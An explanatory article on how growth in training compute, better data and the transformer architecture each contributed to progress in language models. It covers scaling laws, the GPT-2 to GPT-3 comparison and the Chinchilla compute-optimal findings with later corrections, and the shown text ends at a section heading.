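# How much compute, data and the transformer each contributed to progress in generative AI

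## What has to be explained and how credit is measured

Generative AI uses computer models to produce new text, images, code or speech. Most systems that write text are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large collections of writing. These models improved very quickly in the early 2020s, and people usually give three causes: developers used far more computation for training, gathered more text and cleaned it better, and adopted the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Hardly anyone denies that all three mattered, but estimates of how much each contributed differ widely, partly because people measure different things.

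In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model named GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, but even on familiar topics it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. By the end of 2022 the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, was answering questions and drafting letters and short programs for the general public. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. Over the same years text-to-image systems, which draw a picture from a written description, went from producing small, blurry images to producing detailed ones that often looked like photographs.

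### Predicting the next token

Before a language model can use a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the probability after "So long and thanks for" is 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

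The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it that training sets. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, called a corpus. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given the true next token a higher probability. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

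The score for this task is the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text above continued with "all", the loss would be −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; with "that", it would be −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averages the loss over the tokens of a test text, as is usual, and a lower average means better prediction. The average cannot reach zero on ordinary prose, because nobody can be certain how every sentence will continue.

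Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it carries the same information on a more readable scale. In an example from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, a model that assigns probability 0.25 to every correct token has a loss of ln 4 and therefore a perplexity of 4. This is loosely equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257.

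Raschka points out that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the test text, the tokenizer and the amount of preceding context all match. Perplexity also does not measure whether an answer is true or an argument is sound. This matters because many of the careful measurements of progress use loss or perplexity, while the public noticed exam scores and useful answers. Part of the difference between these measures comes from training after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model, told to translate "The small dog" into French, replied that the small dog crossed the road, because it had learned to continue text. Instruction tuning, a later and much smaller stage that uses instructions paired with good responses, taught such models to follow instructions.

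### Counting compute

Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a transformer there is a convenient estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, derives the factor of 6 in full. In the forward pass, the model multiplies incoming values by its parameters and adds up the products, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because, at every layer, the computer has to find the effect of both the layer's parameters and the values that entered the layer. It needs the effect of those values to carry the calculation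 back to the previous layer. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on just over 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. According to How To Scale Your Model, for a model that represents each token by about 8,000 numbers, these comparisons account for most of the compute once passages exceed roughly 64,000 tokens. Some newer models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For them, N has to be the number of parameters in use, or the estimate will be far too high.

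Crediting compute and data separately is awkward because D is a factor of C in the formula. A developer who keeps the model the same size and trains it on ten times as much text also uses ten times as much compute, so a tally that lists both "more data" and "more compute" counts the same change twice. A consistent tally can treat N and D as the factors and leave out compute, or it can treat C as the factor and separately assess how well the developer divided it between a larger model and more text.

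Replacing a billion tokens of spam with a billion tokens of careful prose may well improve the model, but it doesn't change the compute estimate, 6ND. So although the amount of text overlaps with compute, its quality behaves more like a better method.

### A common unit for better methods

Methods have no natural unit of measurement. The best-known change of method in this period was the move from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and at each step updates a fixed-size summary of what it has read. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a computer cannot process all the tokens of a passage at once.

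The transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate the tokens of a passage to one another directly, without such a running summary. During training it can process the tokens in parallel, which suits modern chips. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the most widely used type of network today.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts the switch as software progress, meaning a fall in the training compute needed for a given result. This includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Many papers call it "algorithmic progress", which is misleading if much of the gain comes from cleaner text.

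To put a number on a particular improvement, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain. They were dealing with techniques that developers add after the initial training, and with the problem that five extra points on one test may be worth more than five on another. Their procedure has four steps:

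1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that has the same compute C and also the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the improvement helps as much, on that measure, as a training run five times larger. The result can differ between measures. A model that learns to use a calculator may improve greatly at arithmetic and not at all at translation, whereas extra training compute tends to help with all tasks. The old method also has to use its compute well, since otherwise the ratio includes gains that could have come from fixing its inefficiency.

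Researchers can rarely carry out all four steps. Training both versions at several sizes gives the clearest answer, but it is so expensive that most such experiments are small. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead. If an improved model beats an unimproved one that had 20 times the compute, the gain is at least 20-fold, but its exact size is unknown. Researchers can also fit a formula to many models from different years, though better methods and bigger budgets tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

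Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs a quarter of that, the gain is 4. If the developer also uses ten times as much compute, 10²³ FLOP, the new model will perform as well as an old-method model trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Effective compute has then grown fortyfold, while actual compute has grown only tenfold.

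This arithmetic holds only if the gain is 4 at every amount of compute. Epoch AI explains that a constant gain like this shifts the whole curve of capability against compute sideways by a fixed distance. But a new method may also make the curve steeper, so its gain might be 2 in a small experiment and 50 in a large training run. For such a scale-dependent improvement, a compute-equivalent gain means little unless we know the amount of compute at which it was measured.

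### Why a percentage is not a plain fact

A statement such as "compute explains 60% of the progress" sounds like a measurement. It presupposes, however, that the progress divides into separate portions, and when the causes interact it does not. The following losses are invented:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Budget 100 times larger | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Together, the two changes lower the loss by 1.0, from 4.0 to 3.0. Adding the larger budget first lowers it by 0.4, and adding the new method then lowers it by another 0.6, so compute gets 40% of the credit. Adding the new method first lowers the loss by only 0.2, and the larger budget then lowers it by 0.8, so compute gets 80% of the credit, even though the four losses are the same.

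Neither order is better justified. The budget alone adds 0.4 and the method alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each factor's credit over all the possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the budget gets (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6 and the method gets (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, which is the same as splitting the joint 0.4 equally. With three factors there are six orders to average. The rule is attractive because the shares always add up to the total and two factors with identical effects receive identical credit. But it is a convention for dividing credit, and the equal split of the joint part comes from that convention, not from the models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*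 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value because its formula for progress is nonlinear, so shares could not be found simply by comparing coefficients.

Other percentages are instead shares of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In the forty-fold example above, the budget contributed one order of magnitude and the method about 0.6, since log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6. The budget's share, calculated without using the loss, is therefore 1 / 1.6, or roughly 62%.

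The two kinds of share can rank compute and the method in opposite orders. If each tenfold increase in budget lowers the old method's loss by 0.2 in the table's example, the old method would need five such increases to get from 4.0 to 3.0. The larger budget supplied two, so the new method gets credit for the other three, a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000. By this count compute contributed 40% and the method 60%, whereas the Shapley division of the loss gave 60% to compute and 40% to the method.

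The reversal comes from valuing the new method only at the large budget, where it works best. This is equivalent to adding the budget first. At the small budget, the new method is worth one order of magnitude out of three, so compute would account for the other two, or 67%.

Another discrepancy arises because real loss curves flatten, so a tenfold increase late in the curve lowers the loss by less than an early one. Two contributions can therefore be credited with the same number of tenfold increases but lower the loss by different amounts, even when the order in which they are added doesn't affect that number.

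## From GPT-2 to GPT-3: a similar design with far more compute

In May 2020, fifteen months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters and almost the same design. Comparing the two models is the closest available substitute for an experiment that changes scale and keeps the architecture fixed, but the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also changed the training corpus.

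### The two models

GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe its corpus, WebText, as 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages. They wanted readable pages but could not check millions by hand, so they used only pages linked in posts on the forum Reddit that other users had rated highly enough.

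*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which kept GPT-2's architecture with one exception. In every second layer, attention covers only a band of nearby tokens, which saves computation. GPT-3 can also take in passages twice as long as GPT-2 can.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Numbers used to represent each token (width) | 1,600 | 12,288 |
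| Longest passage | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Corpus | roughly 10 billion tokens | roughly 500 billion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | not published | 300 billion |
| Training compute | not published | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |

The 6ND rule gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, which would take ten years on a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-2's compute can be estimated only roughly. If its training dataset, WebText, held about 10 billion tokens, each pass through it took about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and twenty passes would total less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute.

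The new corpus also had a different main source, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, much of which is junk. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to cut 45 terabytes of text down to 570 gigabytes. They removed near-duplicates and added two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. They also sampled trusted sources more often than size alone would suggest. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Such cleaning and weighting count as software progress, so GPT-3 combined a large increase in compute with a better method, and nobody measured that method's compute-equivalent gain.

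### The scaling laws behind the decision

OpenAI had reason to expect that such a large run would produce a better model. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had published measurements of how a transformer's loss depends on its size, data and compute. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, and measured the loss on text they had held back. Their parameter count, N, excludes the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

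Three power laws fitted the results, with C in FLOP:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

Each law applies when only one thing is scarce. The first assumes plenty of text and training time. The second assumes a large model, with training stopped once the loss on held-back text no longer falls. The third assumes that the developer divides the compute optimally between model size and training tokens. The exponents matter most, because the large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The trends held over about eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and two in data.

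With an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute divides the loss by 100^0.05, or about 1.26, which is a fall of about a fifth. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. Even that is optimistic in the long run, because the formula lets the loss approach zero, which cannot happen with real text. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would contradict each other at around 10¹² parameters, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They had no theory to explain why the laws held.

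"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the shape of a transformer made surprisingly little difference to its loss. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Only extreme shapes, such as a single layer, fell clearly off the trend. These results apply only to proportions within a transformer, and a later section covers the paper's comparison of transformers with LSTMs.

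The laws also implied that the best use of ten times the compute was to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI broadly followed this approach with GPT-3, using fewer than two training tokens per parameter, but researchers at DeepMind later showed that a smaller model trained on more text would have been a better use of the compute. The forecast of loss was more accurate. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found only small departures from it.

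### What GPT-3 could do

The GPT-3 paper took its title from few-shot learning, in which a user puts worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. GPT-2 could do a little of this, but Radford and colleagues judged its performance without task-specific training to be far from usable in practice. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly after seeing examples, and GPT-3 answered 29.9% correctly.

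OpenAI's smaller models help show how much of that gain came from the corpus. Brown and colleagues trained seven of them on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. One had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, and took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about 1/130 of GPT-3's total. This model has the same corpus, token count and basic design as GPT-3, but differs from GPT-2 in both its corpus and its length of training.

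| Test (percent correct) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Small GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with examples | 4.1 | 9.7 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), no examples | 63.2 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions), with examples | – | 32.1 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition, with examples | – | 4.5 | 100 |
| Deleting stray symbols from a word, with examples | – | 4.2 | 67.2 |
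| SAT word analogies, with examples | – | 40.6 | 65.2 |

On Natural Questions, GPT-3 gained about 26 points over GPT-2. About 6 of those points came with model size held constant, and the other 20 came with the larger model. This split is approximate because the two teams did not use identical prompts. It also measures the new corpus's effect only in a small model, which is the problem of order described earlier. No 175-billion-parameter model was trained on WebText, so the benefit of the better corpus at full size is unknown. In the LAMBADA row, GPT-2's 63.2% relied on a filter that ruled out unlikely final words. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.7%.

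Translation is the clearest case in which much of the improvement came from the data. GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 39.2 when given examples. But OpenAI had removed non-English pages from GPT-2's corpus, WebText, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, whereas 7% of the words in GPT-3's corpus were in other languages. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 29.2 when translating Romanian into English. The language pair is different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a model smaller than GPT-2 could evidently translate tolerably once its corpus contained the languages.

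Arithmetic points the other way, because the small model was trained on the same corpus as GPT-3 and could barely add. GPT-3 probably didn't succeed by memorising sums. Brown and colleagues searched the corpus for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, while GPT-3 solved 80% of such problems. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to calculate the answers rather than recall them.

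Larger models also made better use of the examples. On LAMBADA, giving examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the smallest model's by about 20. Larger models also wrote more convincing news articles of around 200 words. Readers asked to tell GPT-3's articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 62% for articles by the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

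### How a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

A hundredfold increase in compute could take a model from failing at addition to mastering it, even though it lowers the loss by only a fifth. This is partly because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. A fall from 3.0 to 2.4 nearly halves perplexity, from 20 to 11.

Because the loss is an average over all tokens, it can also hide a skill going from useless to reliable. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.002, which is too little to see on the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to an economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

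Many tests also count an answer as correct only if every token is right. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. If the probability per token rises to 0.9, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers disagree about this last effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, after which scores rose sharply. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP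 did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

Scale overcame one apparent limit of GPT-3's architecture. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because the model uses only the text before each token, and they suggested training a large model that uses the text on both sides. But Google's PaLM, which has the same one-directional design, later rose above chance when its developers went from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

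Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage". *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) summarizes their argument as a claim that sudden abilities appear only under scoring rules that are nonlinear or all-or-nothing. The results of Wei and colleagues partly support this, because loss on six of their tasks improved steadily even among small models whose scores stayed near zero. Wei and colleagues still thought the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right, and because the loss did not show at what model size the score would start to rise sharply.

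On two-digit addition, GPT-3 models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 4.5%, 8.9%, 11.9%, 55.5% and 100%. Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters multiplies the compute by nearly 14 with no model in between, so the scores don't show whether accuracy jumped suddenly or rose steeply but continuously.

Some abilities seem to have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads* studies a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, regardless of the scoring rule. Depth can therefore determine whether a model has a particular skill, even though Kaplan and colleagues found that it hardly affected average loss.

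More recent work makes the two sides look less opposed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size can differ in whether they acquire an ability, depending on the random numbers used to start training, and that the training step at which the ability appears is also partly random. Altering a few attention components could bring out an ability before it arose naturally. The paper connects these findings with a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues (2024) that models learn many separate skills abruptly and that these small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve. If that is right, the same process produces both smooth loss and sudden skills, and addition appears over a range of compute rather than at a fixed amount. Any single test is also a poor basis for dividing credit, because a tenfold increase in compute may add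 nothing to the score or nearly everything, depending on where the threshold lies.

### Where the compute came from

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubled about every five months and increased about 10,000-fold over the period. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, most of it from higher spending.

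Developers can raise compute by using faster chips, using more chips at once, or training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Measured in orders of magnitude, this accounts for about a fifth of a fivefold annual increase in compute, so the rest must come from more and faster chips. For a period starting in 2018, Epoch AI attributes a larger share, about a third, to longer runs.

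The same growth can also be divided between larger budgets and cheaper computation. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for cheaper computation. By this count, larger budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth. That factor of 1.4 fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The budget share overlaps with the share from longer runs, since a longer run costs more.

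If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases a hundredfold in a little under three years. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent still held at today's scale, the extra compute alone would lower the loss by about a fifth in that time. Longer training runs will probably contribute less to this growth in future. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, after which they would have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth rate.

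## Chinchilla: the same compute spent on more text

For almost two years after GPT-3, developers of the largest language models kept adding parameters, but most still used about 300 billion tokens of text or fewer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, showed that this was a poor use of compute. It compared DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with a new one, Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text.

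### Gopher and Chinchilla

Both models are transformers with 80 layers, but Chinchilla's layers are half as wide. Both were trained on the same collection of web pages, books, news and code, mixed in slightly different proportions.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
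| Training compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same amount of training compute. The 6ND rule gives Chinchilla about a sixth more, but more detailed counts for Gopher give 5.8 or 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla needs about a quarter of the compute Gopher does to produce each token.

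Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. Half of those eight involve mathematics or logic, so model size may matter more there, although scores on single tasks are noisy.

The extra text explains only part of the improvement. DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored the parameters more precisely during training and slightly altered the tokenizer. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and higher precision clearly lowered the loss. More training text also makes it more likely that a model has already seen some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on pure prediction tests and more on MMLU and BIG-bench.

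### Finding the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted the result from more than 400 smaller transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and amount of training text.

They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. If the model is too small, it can't make full use of the text, and if it is too large, the budget runs out after too few tokens. The loss therefore forms a valley, and its lowest point marks the best size. Lastly, they fitted a formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

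L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The term A / N^α is the additional loss from having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To find the best split for a budget C, substitute D = C / 6N and look for the lowest loss. It occurs where

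α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At that point, adding 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as adding 1% more text. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β / (α + β).

The three methods gave values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the exponent a, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.5 makes both the model and the amount of text 3.2 times larger, whereas their exponent puts most of the increase into the model. For Gopher's compute budget, the new estimates gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind built a model at the top of that range.

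### Both models in the formula

With the published constants, the formula predicts these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited model size, A / N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text, B / D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total | 1.993 | 1.937 |

By this formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031 compared with Gopher, and its additional text lowers it by 0.088. The formula also implies that 1% more text would have lowered Gopher's loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters.

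The published constants were slightly wrong. At Chinchilla's scale they imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this.

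The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They bring the best ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. But they also reduce Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.057 to 0.026, with a loss of 1.974 against Gopher's 2.000. The text term still changes the most between the two models, falling from 0.132 to 0.075.

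Adding the two terms is a simplification, because it treats a shortage of parameters and a shortage of text as independent. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found that addition left errors about three times as large as those from a formula in which the worse shortage dominates. *Skaling* (2026) also links the two terms, and on one large set of runs its formula had about a third of the original formula's error when predicting the loss of larger models. If the terms interact, the exact split between them is less reliable than the conclusion that Gopher needed more text.

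### Why Kaplan's advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result, corrected one choice after another, and estimated the exponent a at each stage. Their results for one dataset were:

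| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts at 0.84 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw measurements gave 0.88, which they then adjusted to 0.73.

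The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to need far less compute than they did, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with the compute budget than it does.

The warm-up is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the smallest models' entire training should have been. Those models needed extra text to get past it. As a result, the need for text seemed to grow slowly as compute increased, and the extra compute appeared to be better spent on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed this result to a learning-rate schedule that wasn't matched to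 each run, but matching it made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which hardly matters in a large model but makes up half of all parameters in a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs at Kaplan and colleagues' model sizes, then analysed them without the embedding parameters. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

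The two explanations differ in detail, but in both the distortion is worst in the smallest models, and extrapolation extended it to models the size of GPT-3. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under various changes and confirmed its advice. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter still depends on the corpus, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio was lower for cleaner text.

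### How much compute the new rule saved

Under the corrected formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on about 890 billion tokens would match Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 2. The original constants give a gain of nearly 4.

Ho and colleagues calculated that the new rule reduces the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of leading models, depending on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute. Both results come from formulas and compare a developer who follows Kaplan and colleagues exactly with one who follows Hoffmann and colleagues exactly. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, nobody knows which rule many developers used. The two rules roughly agree for small models and diverge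 as compute grows, so the gain also depends on scale.

Leading developers have recently increased training compute fivefold a year, a rate at which it grows by a factor of 2 to 4 in five to ten months. The gain from the new rule was therefore equivalent to less than a year of compute growth, but it required only more text and no additional compute. A tally based on compute (C) counts the whole gain as a better method, while one based on parameters (N) and training text (D) would record a large benefit from more text and a smaller loss from fewer parameters.

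### Training past the compute-optimal point

Developers soon went far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, as Epoch AI's records show:

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
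| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 554 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 14 trillion | 438 |

For mixtures of experts, the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. Kimi K2, released in July 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on about 16 tokens per parameter, but 484 per parameter in use at any one time. Among ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter.

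Chinchilla's rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models well past the compute-optimal point because, it explained in a passage quoted by the tutorial *Scaling laws*, they then outperform compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run.

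Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, is an extreme case. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model would need about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens to reach the same loss. The smaller model takes 5.5 times as much compute to train but less than a quarter as much to run, so it uses less compute overall once it has processed about 11 trillion tokens. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, and at that rate the smaller model would reach this point in about three months. These figures are only illustrative, because 15 trillion tokens is far outside the range in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula.

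*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that small, heavily trained models are even more attractive when developers have a model try each problem several times. Such models are small only in parameter count. Llama 3 8B, for example, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice as much compute to train.

### How much text is left

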